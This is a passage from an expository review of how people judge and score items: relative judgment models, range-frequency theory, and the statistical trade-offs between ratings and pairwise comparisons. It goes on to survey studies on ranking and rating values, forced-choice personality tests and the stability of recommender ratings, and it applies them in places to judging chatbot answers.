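Stewart's reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), reported higher accuracy after the largest jumps than after medium ones in four datasets from different laboratories. When he refitted the model to each participant's individual answers, it predicted some of this rise, but still too little. The fit improved when he let the model compare a stimulus with the one two trials back if that one was much closer, but it still fell short for two of the four datasets. Stewart acknowledged that if the model could draw on any earlier stimulus, it would in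 effect become a model of long-term memory.

A similar dispute followed over unevenly spaced tones, where the same difference in loudness can mean a move of one label or two, depending on the starting tone. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, showed that a listener could label such tones using a table that gives the next label for each combination of previous label and perceived difference. Their model fitted the data about as well as its main rival. But the listener has to remember the table, so the dispute shifted to whether that memory counts as absolute.

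Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested this more directly by asking people to make the comparison that the model assumes. Sixteen students saw lines of eight lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes each differed from the last, from 0 to 7. Guessing would give 12.5% correct. When the same line appeared twice in a row, the students correctly reported no change only 35% of the time. For the larger jumps, they did no better than chance. Guest and colleagues then added each reported jump to the previous line's number to get a label for each line. These labels were far less accurate than the ones people give in ordinary absolute identification, and they weren't more accurate for the shortest and longest lines, as those labels usually are.

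Another group of students labelled the lines and, in a separate task, picked the line that matched a target from a display of all eight. In both tasks, they also did better with lines at the ends of the range. Guest and colleagues think this suggests that people label a line by comparing it with memories of the whole set, though they caution that similar results don't prove similar mental processes. They also note that the relative judgment model may describe an unconscious process that people can't report on, and that their students learned the size of each jump but not the number of the line.

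These results are stronger evidence against the model than against comparisons as a way of judging. The students had to say how large a difference was, rather than which line was longer. They also could no longer see the previous line, whereas judges who compare two images or two written answers can usually look back and forth. But the experiment is a reason to be cautious about graded comparisons, in which judges report how much better one answer is.

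### Ratings depend on the rest of the set

Whichever account of labelling is right, people rate things partly by their surroundings. In the 1960s Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, in which a rating is a compromise between two habits. Judges divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal parts, one for each point on the scale. They also try to use all the points equally often. The judgment of item $i$ in set $k$ is

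$$J_{ik} = w R_{ik} + (1-w) F_{ik}$$

where $R_{ik}$ is the item's position between the worst and best items, $F_{ik}$ is its position in the rank order, and the weight $w$ is usually about 0.5.

Suppose one judge rates five essays with true qualities of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100. The essay with a quality of 60 is halfway up the range, so $R$ is 0.5. It is better than three of the other four, so $F$ is 0.75. With equal weights, $J$ is 0.625, which is a rating of 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. A second judge rates a stronger batch, with qualities of 20, 60, 80, 90 and 100. The same essay is still halfway up the range but is now better than only one other, so its rating is 3.25.

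The order within each batch is correct, but the second judge gives the 80 a rating of 4.75, the same rating the first judge gave the 60. Subtracting each judge's average makes this worse, since the second judge's average is higher only because that judge had better essays. The 60 is then 1.1 points above its judge's average, and the 80 is only 0.4 above. A judge who compared the two essays directly would not have this problem.

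The order of the items also affects their ratings. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (2013) describes an analysis of the "Idol" television contests, which found that singers who followed a weak contestant tended to get worse evaluations than those who followed a strong one. Other researchers have found this pull toward the previous rating, called assimilation, in scores for Olympic athletes and in ratings of essays. But judges who believed that successive gymnasts had different nationalities showed the opposite effect, contrast, while those who believed the nationalities were the same showed assimilation. An analyst therefore can't correct for order by adding or subtracting a standard amount. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (2023) proposes detecting order effects by having people rate the same items twice and checking whether their ratings change more when the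 order changes.

### From tones to essays and chatbot answers

Of the effects in this research, those of context transfer most easily to written work. They may even be stronger there, because nobody tells essay markers the correct score after each essay. Stewart and colleagues simulated their model without feedback, with listeners relying on their own last answer instead. The information in each answer about the current tone fell from 1.23 to 0.73 bits, while the information about the previous answer rose from 0.05 to 0.82 bits. If markers work this way, one generous score will raise the scores that follow.

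The limit of about six classes does not apply directly to essays, because they differ in accuracy, organisation, style and much else, and the limit rises with the number of properties. But Pollack and Ficks's listeners rated each property separately, while a judge who gives one overall score has to combine them first, so their 150 classes do not show how finely people can score essays. Judges of essays can also consult written descriptions of each score or sample essays, and experienced judges may remember what a typical 4 looks like. Some musicians with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 notes, so the limit for ordinary listeners does not apply to everyone.

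Researchers also can't expect people to compare chatbot answers as near-perfectly as they compare tones. A higher tone is higher for everyone, but one chatbot answer may be more accurate and the other clearer, so judges have to decide which matters more. This may partly explain why Lv and colleagues' experts often disagreed about which research report was better. Because neither report had a correct label, researchers can't tell from agreement alone whether the experts had different priorities or made errors.

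## When does a fixed budget go further on ratings than on comparisons?

A researcher who can pay for 90 judgments of ten answers may learn more from ratings than from comparisons, even if the ratings are noisier. This is because each comparison shows only which of two answers is better.

### What a direction is worth

Suppose a judge compares two items and perceives the gap between them with an error of variance $t^2$. If the judge reported the size of that gap, the average of $m$ reports would have a variance of $t^2/m$. But the judge only names a winner, so the analyst has to estimate the gap from the share of wins.

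When the two items are almost equally good, the share of wins in $m$ comparisons has a variance of $1/(4m)$. Under Thurstone's model, a small gap $\delta$ lifts the expected share above 50% by $\delta/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$. Dividing by that slope turns the share back into a gap, with a variance of

$$\frac{1}{4m} \times 2\pi t^2 = \frac{\pi t^2}{2m}$$

When two items are nearly equal, estimating the gap between them from choices gives 1.57 times the variance of estimating it from the same number of reported gaps, so it takes 157 choices to match 100 reports with the same underlying error. The number rises as the items get further apart, to 228 choices when the gap equals the standard deviation of the error and 763 when it is twice as large. By then the better item wins 98% of the time, so another win adds little information about how far ahead it is.

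### Ninety judgments of ten items

Now let there be $n$ items of similar quality and a budget of $B$ judgments, and let each rating have an error variance of $s^2$. Each item gets $B/n$ ratings, so its average has a variance of $ns^2/B$, and the estimated difference between two items has a variance of

$$V_{\text{ratings}} = \frac{2ns^2}{B}$$

If the researcher spreads comparisons evenly over all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each pair gets $m = 2B/(n(n-1))$ of them. The direct comparisons of two items estimate their difference with a variance of $\pi t^2/(2m)$. There is also indirect evidence, because the judges compared both items with each of the other $n-2$. Every such route has two steps and twice the variance, so it is worth half as much as the direct one. Altogether the evidence is worth $1 + (n-2)/2 = n/2$ times the direct comparisons alone, and the variance is about

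$$V_{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{\pi t^2}{2m} \times \frac{2}{n} = \frac{\pi (n-1)t^2}{2B}$$

This example uses ten items, 90 judgments, $s^2 = 1$ and $t^2 = 2$, so a comparison is exactly as noisy as the difference between two ratings. The last column gives the chance that the analyst puts two items in the wrong order when their true qualities differ by 0.5.

| What the budget buys | Variance of a difference | Chance of the wrong order |
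|---|---|---|
| 90 ratings, no offsets | 0.22 | 14% |
| 90 comparisons | 0.31 | 19% |
| 90 ratings from 90 judges, offset variance of 1 | 0.44 | 23% |
| 180 ratings from 180 judges, offset variance of 1 | 0.22 | 14% |

Ratings win in the first case. Comparisons would still lose if their error variance fell to 1.6, which is 20% less noise than in the difference between two ratings. They win only if

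$$t^2 < \frac{4n}{\pi(n-1)}\,s^2$$

which is 1.41 for ten items and approaches 1.27 for large sets.

The third row adds an offset for each judge, because some are harsh and others generous. If every rating comes from a different person, the offset acts as extra error, the variance of a rating doubles to 2, and comparisons do better. But if nine judges each rate all ten items, the offsets cancel and the variance returns to 0.22. If 18 judges each rate five items, and every two items share the same number of judges, correcting for the offsets brings the variance to 0.25. So the offset favours comparisons mainly when each judge sees very few items.

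The last row accounts for the effort of reading. A judge must read two items to make a comparison, and for long answers reading may be most of the work. If a comparison costs as much as two ratings, the same money buys 180 ratings, and ratings are again the better choice, even with the offsets. In general, if a comparison costs as much as $c$ ratings, the threshold for $t^2$ is divided by $c$.

Ratings have another weakness, which the formula misses because it treats them as continuous. If a judge gives two close items a 6 every time, further ratings from that judge will never separate them. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies users who each have their own unknown thresholds for giving a higher score. Only a user with a threshold between two items can separate them, and finding such a user requires collecting ratings. The paper concludes that a fine-grained ranking takes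 far fewer samples with comparisons than with ratings.

### Which pairs to compare

According to the formula, a researcher who doubles the number of items needs roughly twice as many judgments to keep the same precision with either ratings or comparisons, as long as the comparisons connect the items well. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, but the researcher doesn't need to compare every pair.

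A poor choice of pairs can waste the budget. Suppose the researcher lines up the ten items and compares only neighbours, with ten comparisons per pair. The estimated difference between neighbours still has a variance of 0.31, but the errors add up along the chain, so the estimated difference between the two ends has a variance of 2.8. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that chains are inefficient in general, as are two clusters of items joined by a single pair. They recommend sparse but well-connected designs when the budget is too small to cover every pair.

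Zhao and colleagues collected comparisons for 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each set of 50 paintings. To check that this was enough, they had a language model judge all the pairs and compared its full ranking with rankings from random subsets of its judgments. With 612 pairs, the rank correlation was 0.986. Half the pairs can therefore closely reproduce one judge's full ranking, though the human specialists may have been noisier than the model.

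### Are comparisons less noisy in practice?

The break-even point depends on $t^2$ and $s^2$, which can only be measured by experiment. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that two ratings are sure to contain all the information in a comparison only if people compare two items by rating each in their heads and subtracting.

They tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers to ratings or comparisons. Workers estimated the area of circles, people's ages from photographs, distances between American cities, the number of spelling mistakes in paragraphs, and the pitch of piano notes. They also judged advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results. Workers giving ratings entered a number for each item, while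 those making comparisons chose the item with the higher number from each pair.

The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items each worker had rated higher, counting a tie as half an error. For the first five tasks they knew the right answers. For taglines and search results, which have no right answer, "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed. These are the results from the 2015 paper:

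| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

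Comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes, the most purely perceptual tasks. Ratings did slightly better for taglines, which are closest to the writing people judge for AI training.

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. In the 2014 version, the error for ratings of city distances was 46% rather than 20%, and comparisons did slightly better than ratings on taglines, with an error of 29% compared with 31%.

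The times are also for whole tasks, not single answers. If the comparison version showed each item once, it asked for half as many answers as the rating version. Each answer would then have taken longer for comparisons in five of the seven tasks, and slightly less time for ages and piano notes. Workers would still have got through the same set of items faster with comparisons.

### From single errors to final estimates

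Fewer errors per judgment don't guarantee a better final estimate, since each comparison carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated the minimax error for each format, which is the error of the best possible method in the worst case. In the notation used above, the average squared error per item is $ns^2/B$ for ratings. For comparisons it lies between two limits:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{nt^2}{B} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{nt^2}{B}$$

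Here $\kappa = \Phi(2M/t)\,(1-\Phi(2M/t))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $M$ is the furthest any item's quality may be from the average. When items are widely spread, $\kappa$ is small and the upper limit is high, because a comparison that one item almost always wins gives little information.

Both formats improve at the same rate as the budget grows, so once there are enough judgments, the choice between them depends on how noisy each one is and how spread out the items are, and hardly at all on the number of items or judgments. However, the limits are too loose to show where the two formats break even. Because $\kappa$ is never above 0.25, the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one. The simpler calculation gives a usable threshold, but only for items of similar quality.

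The researchers also tested final estimates directly by repeatedly drawing five workers at random from each format, fitting scores to their answers, and comparing the scores with the truth for three of the tasks. Kendall's tau measures how well two orders match, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Tau, comparisons | Tau, ratings |
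|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks. They also gave more accurate values for distances and, by a smaller margin, for piano notes. For spelling, the two formats gave almost equally accurate values.

The result for distances is odd because pooling should reduce errors. A tau of 0.085 means that the pooled ratings put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order, although single workers were supposedly wrong only 20% of the time. The 20% covers only consecutive items, which may have been easier to tell apart, and one wildly wrong guess in miles can distort an average of five guesses. The poor result may reflect how the analysts combined the ratings as much as how well people rate.

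Shah and colleagues advise researchers to try both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. This advice is sensible for circles and distances, but harder to follow for essays or chatbot responses, which may have no known answers to check against.

### A test with software developers

Software teams often estimate the effort a task will take in story points, which have no unit and mean different things in different teams. Khan, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning*, asked whether developers would find it easier to say which of two tasks needs more effort.

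In their first experiment, five professionals rated ten tasks and compared ten pairs of different tasks. A comparison took 30.8 seconds on average and a rating 37.9 seconds, even though a comparison meant reading two descriptions. Two of the five were slower at comparing, and two others accounted for almost all of the average time saved. Mean confidence on a five-point scale was 3.2 for comparisons and 2.8 for ratings, but this difference came entirely from one person, who reported 4 for comparisons and 2 for ratings. The other four reported the same confidence in both formats.

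The second experiment used six teams of students, who judged tasks from their own course projects. Within each team, some students rated every task and the others compared ten pairs. The students took 14.2 seconds per comparison and 15.2 seconds per rating, but comparisons were faster in only three of the six teams. Students were more confident in their comparisons (4.05) than in their ratings (3.58).

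Higher confidence did not lead to more agreement. When Khan and colleagues converted the students' ratings into choices, teammates agreed on 70% of pairs if they had rated and 54% if they had compared (kappa 0.35 versus 0.09). The professionals also agreed slightly more when rating (75% versus 72%), but their comparisons matched the project's original estimates more often than their ratings did (76% versus 70%). These differences could easily be chance, because each team had only two or three students per format and the professionals judged different tasks in each format. Khan and colleagues conclude that the two formats are similarly reliable here.

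If the times are typical, comparing two short descriptions takes about 0.8 to 0.9 times as long as rating one. For ten items and $s^2 = 1$, that raises the break-even value of $t^2$ from 1.41 to between 1.5 and 1.7, so comparisons would still need to be less noisy than the difference between two ratings. These times are little evidence about texts that take ten minutes to read.

### Spending on both

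A researcher can split the budget between ratings and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, simulated judgments of 100 items and fitted one set of scores to ratings and comparisons together. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score marks the line between favourable and unfavourable ratings, and estimates that score from the data. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and every item mattered equally, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix performed almost identically, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

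In one simulation, part of the budget went to ratings, which were used to pick the likely best items, and the rest went to comparing those items. This mix did better than either format alone when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings and errors about the best items counted most. In one version, comparisons cost eight times as much, both formats allowed only two answers, and the items belonged to five known groups. The weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and above 0.9 for a mix. The mix's correlation barely changed as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget.

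Part of this gain comes from choosing pairs well, since the simulation picked pairs at random when it had no ratings. The simulated judges also followed the fitted model's assumptions, which real judges may not. Still, it makes sense to use cheap ratings to rule out the poor items, where a comparison would have an obvious winner, and save comparisons for close contests near the top. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) similarly combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons when the budget is small.

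Fageot and colleagues also note that most of the effort of judging a long text or video goes into reading or watching it. A judge who has already read ten essays to rate them can compare two of them with little extra work, so adding a second format may take much less effort than the first.

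## What has survey research found about ranking and rating values?

In surveys of values, nearly every item on the list is a good thing, so ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Most parents, for example, will say it is very or extremely important for a child to be honest, and many will say the same about good manners, obedience and common sense. Ranking prevents this clustering because a respondent who puts honesty first has to put other values lower.

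Ranking five values settles all ten pairwise comparisons at once, and it prevents circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some researchers also preferred rankings because of how they defined a value. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) explain in *Two of a kind* that the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as a preference for one way of living over its opposite, which calls for a ranking. Kluckhohn called values "conceptions of the desirable", which allows for ratings because a person can find any number of things highly desirable.

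### One list in two formats

In 1980 the General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults, tested both ranking and rating on a list of 13 qualities in children that the sociologist Melvin Kohn had used. Interviewers asked two-thirds of the respondents, chosen at random, to pick the three most desirable qualities, the most desirable of those three, the three least important and the least important of all. These choices determine the order of 55 of the 78 possible pairs. The remaining third rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

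Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that ranking and rating put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole. An earlier version of their analysis, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, reports a rank correlation of 0.966 between the average rankings and average ratings for 973 parents. Honesty came first in both, and "acting as a boy or girl should" came last.

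| Quality | Ranked in the top three | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3% | 25% |

Each parent picks three of the 13 qualities, so the ranking column must add up to 300%. The rating column adds up to 445%, which means the average parent rated between four and five qualities extremely important.

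Rankings and ratings gave different results for how the values were related. Kohn's theory was that parents range from those who stress self-direction (curiosity, good judgment) to those who stress conformity (obedience, neatness). Alwin and Krosnick looked for this pattern with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many answers by a few hidden variables. The rankings yielded one dimension, with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other. In the ratings, all 13 qualities were positively correlated, and the analysis needed two factors. In the earlier version, those factors correlated at 0.68, so parents who cared more about self-direction also seemed to care more about conformity.

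When the published analysis added a factor for the tendency to rate everything high, the correlation between the two values became slightly negative. The sign of the correlation therefore depended on whether the analyst treated generally high ratings as a response habit or as an opinion about children.

The rankings were also more closely linked to the parents' backgrounds. Education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the differences between parents on the self-direction dimension when parents ranked, and 27% when they rated. The earlier version takes this as a sign that rankings are more valid. But the theory that better-educated parents favour self-direction came largely from studies that used rankings, so the test favours rankings. The one-dimensional model also fitted the rankings rather poorly, with a fit index of 0.66, where values above 0.8 usually count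 as good.

### People who rate everything alike

In *Satisficing*, named after Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) looked more closely at the people who had rated. Of 468 respondents, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. Range-frequency theory describes these people poorly because they use the points on the scale so unevenly.

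Respondents with less education differentiated less in their ratings. The variance of a person's 13 ratings averaged 0.32 among those who hadn't finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. This fits the idea that people rate everything alike to save effort. Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to differentiate more than people without children, since the subject matters more to them, but parents differentiated no more, and on one measure slightly less. Some people who give equal ratings may actually value the items equally.

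Krosnick and Alwin then dropped respondents step by step, beginning with those who had rated all 13 qualities the same. The correlation between self-direction and conformity went from −0.12 in the full sample to −0.47 after they removed everyone who rated eight or more qualities alike. The correlation between education and self-direction also grew in size, from 0.15 to 0.35. In the published version, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), they concluded that the remaining respondents' ratings resemble rankings, and that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

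Dropping these people could by itself produce a negative correlation. Suppose two values are unrelated and normally distributed, and the analyst removes the 42% of people whose scores on the two are closest together. Those who remain are high on one value and low on the other more often than chance, and the correlation among them is −0.25. The variance of each value also grows by about a third. Krosnick and Alwin report that the variances in their subsamples didn't change, which counts against this explanation. Still, the people who differentiate may hold different values from those who don't, so we can't infer from their answers what the others would have said with more effort.

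### Why rankings make values look opposed

Suppose people rank honesty, obedience and curiosity, and each value scores 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Each person's scores add up to 6, so someone who puts honesty first has 3 points left for the other two values, while someone who puts it last has 5. Even if all six orders are equally common, so that people's preferences show no pattern, the scores for any two values have a correlation of −0.5.

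Researchers call data *ipsative* when each person's scores have a fixed total. A fixed total has no variance, so for $p$ items with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average covariance $c$,

$$0 = p\sigma^2 + p(p-1)c$$

which makes the average correlation $c/\sigma^2 = -1/(p-1)$. This is −0.5 for three items and only −0.08 for 13, so it can't account for a strong opposition between two particular qualities on Kohn's list.

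The fixed total also affects factor analysis, because it forces the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to a factor, to sum to zero. If curiosity and judgment have positive loadings, other qualities must have negative ones. Every dimension an analyst finds in rankings will therefore run between two opposites. The data can still show which qualities are at each end, so it is informative that obedience, manners and neatness ended up together. But rankings can't show that parents who value self-direction highly care little about conformity, because a parent who values both highly has no way to say so.

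Rankings also make it hard to compare people. Here are three people's ratings of the same values from 1 to 7, with the points from their rankings in brackets:

| Person | Honesty | Obedience | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 (3) | 6 (2) | 5 (1) |
| Ben | 4 (3) | 3 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Dee | 5 (1) | 6 (2) | 7 (3) |

Ana and Ben rank the values identically, and Ben ranks honesty higher than Dee does, but Dee rates honesty higher than Ben does. If Ben is just a harsh rater, using rankings correctly removes the effect of his low numbers. If he cares less than the others about all three values, using rankings removes a real difference between him and Ana. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings doesn't help, because it makes the data ipsative, and Ana and Ben then both get 1, 0 and −1.

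### Do ratings predict attitudes better?

If Ben's low ratings reflect what he believes, they should help predict his opinions on other questions. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, tested this by having participants both rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge how ethical 74 behaviours were. They chose 18 pairs of a value and a related attitude in advance, and added 18 links between the value of honesty and judgments of dishonest acts. Across these 36 correlations, ratings predicted the attitudes and judgments better than rankings did.

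They also divided the participants into three equal groups by how many values each person had rated differently. Ratings tended to predict better than rankings in the group that differentiated least and in the middle group. Rankings should have done best in the group that differentiated least if they extract real preferences from people who are too lazy to distinguish between values. The result makes sense if people in these two groups held many of the values about equally, because a ranking then forces them to invent an order, which adds noise.

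The study puts rankings at a greater disadvantage than the General Social Survey did, because few people can put 42 values in a meaningful order. It also tests differences between people, which rankings capture less well because everyone's ranks add up to the same total. Ratings could look more valid than they are if people who tend to give high numbers did so for both the values and the questions about attitudes. But the same people used both formats, which is a strength, and this is enough to show that forcing people to differentiate doesn't always make their answers more valid.

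According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, studies from 1979 and 1980 that repeated Rokeach's survey found that rankings generally had only slightly higher correlations over time than ratings. But one of these studies, by Rankin and Grube, found that ratings had somewhat higher predictive validity.

### Asking the same people two months apart

Moors and colleagues argued that part of the disagreement came from analysing the two formats differently. In 2012 they asked 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel about 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay, generous holidays and a chance to use initiative, and asked them again at least two months later. They randomly assigned people to rank both times, rate both times or switch formats. In the ranking task, people chose only the three most important aspects and the least important one.

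They sorted people into groups with similar priorities. For ratings they used a model that separates a person's general level from the person's priorities:

$$\log \frac{P(Y_{ij} = m)}{P(Y_{ij} = m-1)} = \alpha_m + \lambda F_i + \beta_{cj}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives item $j$, and $\alpha_m$ reflects how common each point on the scale is. $F_i$ is the person's tendency to give high ratings, which raises the chance of a higher rating equally for every item, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this effect. The remaining term, $\beta_{cj}$, is the relative importance of item $j$ to people in group $c$.

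Rankings and ratings both produced an "intrinsic" group, who cared most about interesting and responsible work, and an "extrinsic" group, who cared more about pay, hours and security. Rankings also produced a third group with social priorities. Ratings produced two others, one that emphasised colleagues and equal treatment, and one, made up of 10% to 13% of respondents, that rated all the items about the same.

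People who ranked twice landed in the same group 86% of the time, and people who rated twice did so 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are kappas of 0.79 and 0.49. That looks like a clear win for rankings, but the ratings had four groups and the rankings three, and most of the movement among raters was into or out of the group concerned with colleagues. Few of them crossed from intrinsic to extrinsic or back:

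| Format in first and second survey | Intrinsic or extrinsic both times | Share of these who switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, ranking | 74% | 8% |
| Rating, rating | 42% | 3% |
| Rating, ranking | 45% | 8% |
| Ranking, rating | 49% | 8% |

People who ranked once and rated once were no more likely to switch groups than people who ranked twice. The ratings left more people outside the two groups, but were at least as stable as the rankings for the people inside them. These percentages come from a model that corrects for uncertainty about who belongs in which group, and would be lower for the raw answers.

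Rankings and ratings gave different results in some places. Good pay was the extrinsic group's most important item in the rankings, but several others came ahead of it in the ratings. Moors and colleagues suggest that people may find it acceptable to put pay in a top three, since everyone works for a living, but awkward to rate it above fair treatment. The rankings also had an order bias, because people were more likely to choose items near the start of the list, but the ratings did not.

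When people who hadn't differentiated between values in their ratings had to rank values two months later, they fell into the three ranking groups in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. Moors and colleagues conclude that forcing these people to choose doesn't bias the results. But the proportions only show that they didn't all end up in one group. Testing whether their choices meant anything would require having them rank twice and checking whether they gave the same answers.

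### Forced-choice questionnaires

Personality tests for job applicants have the same problem as value surveys, and applicants also have a reason to exaggerate. Anyone can give "I finish what I start" the top rating. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the applicant instead sees a small block of statements about different traits and picks the one that fits best, and sometimes also the one that fits worst, much as in best-worst scaling. If the statements are equally flattering, the applicant will find it harder to tell which choice will impress an employer.

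Traditional scoring of these tests adds up the points for each trait, which makes the scores ipsative. An applicant can't score high on every trait, and an employer has trouble telling which of two applicants is more conscientious, as with Ben and Dee.

In 2011 Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a model that avoids the fixed total. They adapt Thurstone's law so that the impression a statement makes depends on the person's traits. If statement $i$ measures trait $a$ and statement $k$ measures trait $b$, the chance of choosing $i$ over $k$ is

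$$P(i \text{ over } k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_k + \lambda_i\eta_a - \lambda_k\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $\eta_a$ and $\eta_b$ are the person's levels of the two traits, $\mu$ is the general appeal of a statement, $\lambda$ is how strongly the statement reflects its trait, and $\psi^2$ is the variance of the random error. The analyst treats each block of three statements as three pairs and estimates all the unknown values together from many people's answers.

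Suppose Cal is one standard deviation above average in both conscientiousness and extraversion, and Dan is one below average in both. All statements have the same appeal, an error variance of 1, and a $\lambda$ of 1 or −1. When Cal and Dan choose between "I finish what I start" and "I love parties", the traits cancel, and each picks the first statement half the time. If the second statement is replaced with "I keep quiet in groups", which has a $\lambda$ of −1 because it indicates low extraversion, the choice depends on the sum of the two traits rather than their difference. Cal then picks "I finish what I start" 92% of the time and Dan 8%.

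One pair gives the difference between the two traits and the other gives their sum, so together they determine a person's level of each trait. Levels are measured from the population average, which makes people comparable. If every statement is flattering and reflects its trait about equally strongly, the answers show little except differences between traits, and the model has much less information about each person's overall level. This is a problem for test designers because a pair with one flattering and one unflattering statement is also the easiest to fake. Kohn's list has no reversed items, so the model couldn't be used to tell from a parent's ranking whether they valued everything highly.

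Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that the forced-choice format is useful in hiring. Cao and Drasgow, in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), found that people with a reason to impress raised their forced-choice scores only a little on average, though scores rose more when the statements in a block were unequally desirable. Salgado and Táuriz (2014) examined how well forced-choice tests predict performance at work and in education. Conscientiousness predicted performance best in tests with partly ipsative scores, where the total can vary between people, and less well in tests with fully fixed totals. Both findings rest partly on comparisons between different tests and different groups of people, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

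### Priorities within a person, differences between people

A researcher who wants to know which values a person would give up for others should ask for a ranking or a set of comparisons. Ratings can provide the same order after the analyst adjusts for the person's general tendency to rate high or low, but they don't show the order of tied values. For this purpose, a ranking seems to be a fair substitute for the longer series of comparisons. In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) used a national survey from the 2006 American elections. People saw five political values, including freedom, equality and morality, in every possible set of three and picked the most and least important in each set, which gave three comparisons of every pair. After the election they ranked the same five values, and Jacoby concludes that the rankings represented the earlier choices quite accurately.

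Researchers can compare how much two people care about honesty by using ratings, or a forced-choice questionnaire with enough reversed statements to recover each person's level. Ratings also reflect people's habits in using the scale, so it helps to measure those habits with a wider range of items, including some that few people would call important. Ratings are usually enough when researchers only want a population's average order of values, because they produce nearly the same order as rankings. Munson and McIntyre estimated in 1979 that ranking takes three times as long.

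A survey with room for both formats could ask people to rank the values first. Moors and colleagues cite an experiment by de Chiusole and Stefanutti in which people differentiated more in their ratings after ranking the same items. But the two sets of answers are then no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that either is right.

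## How stable are one person's ratings from one day to the next?

Moors and colleagues asked the same people twice, which surveys of values seldom do. Repeat questions are easier to ask with recommender systems, programs that predict what films, books or products a user will like, usually from ratings of other items. A website can ask its users to rate the same films again.

*Natural noise* is inconsistency in the ratings of users who aren't trying to mislead anyone, unlike those who rate a film to promote or sink it. For example, a user might give a film four stars in March and three in May because of a bad day, a change of taste or a friend's opinion.

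### Rating the same films again

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) reports an early test. Users of their film recommender rated the films they had seen from a list of 500, on a scale of 1 to 10. Six weeks later, the researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same list again, and 22 replied. Three had given exactly the same ratings both times, so the researchers discarded their replies as copies. For the other 19 users, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

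As with Lv and colleagues' experts, the highest correlation any model's predictions can have with the users' next ratings is the square root of this reliability, or 0.91. Hill and colleagues' recommender reached 0.62, and the ratings of two well-known film critics reached only 0.22.

Under the normal model used earlier for two judges, a correlation of 0.83 means that a person's ratings before rounding would put two random films in the same order on both occasions 81% of the time. The figure for ordinary users may be lower. People who volunteer to rate 500 titles again are probably keener than most, and the check for perfect matches would have missed anyone who copied only some of their old answers. If the researchers pooled all 19 users, the correlation would also be higher because some users consistently rate more generously than others.

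Ratings in the middle of a scale should be less stable than those at the ends, even if every impression is equally noisy. Suppose a user gives each of five ratings equally often, and the impressions behind them have a correlation of 0.83 between sessions. The user would repeat a 1 or a 5 about 67% of the time, a 2 or a 4 about 38%, and a 3 about 34%. The end ratings are more stable because each covers all opinions beyond a certain point and can change in only one direction, while a middle rating can change in either.

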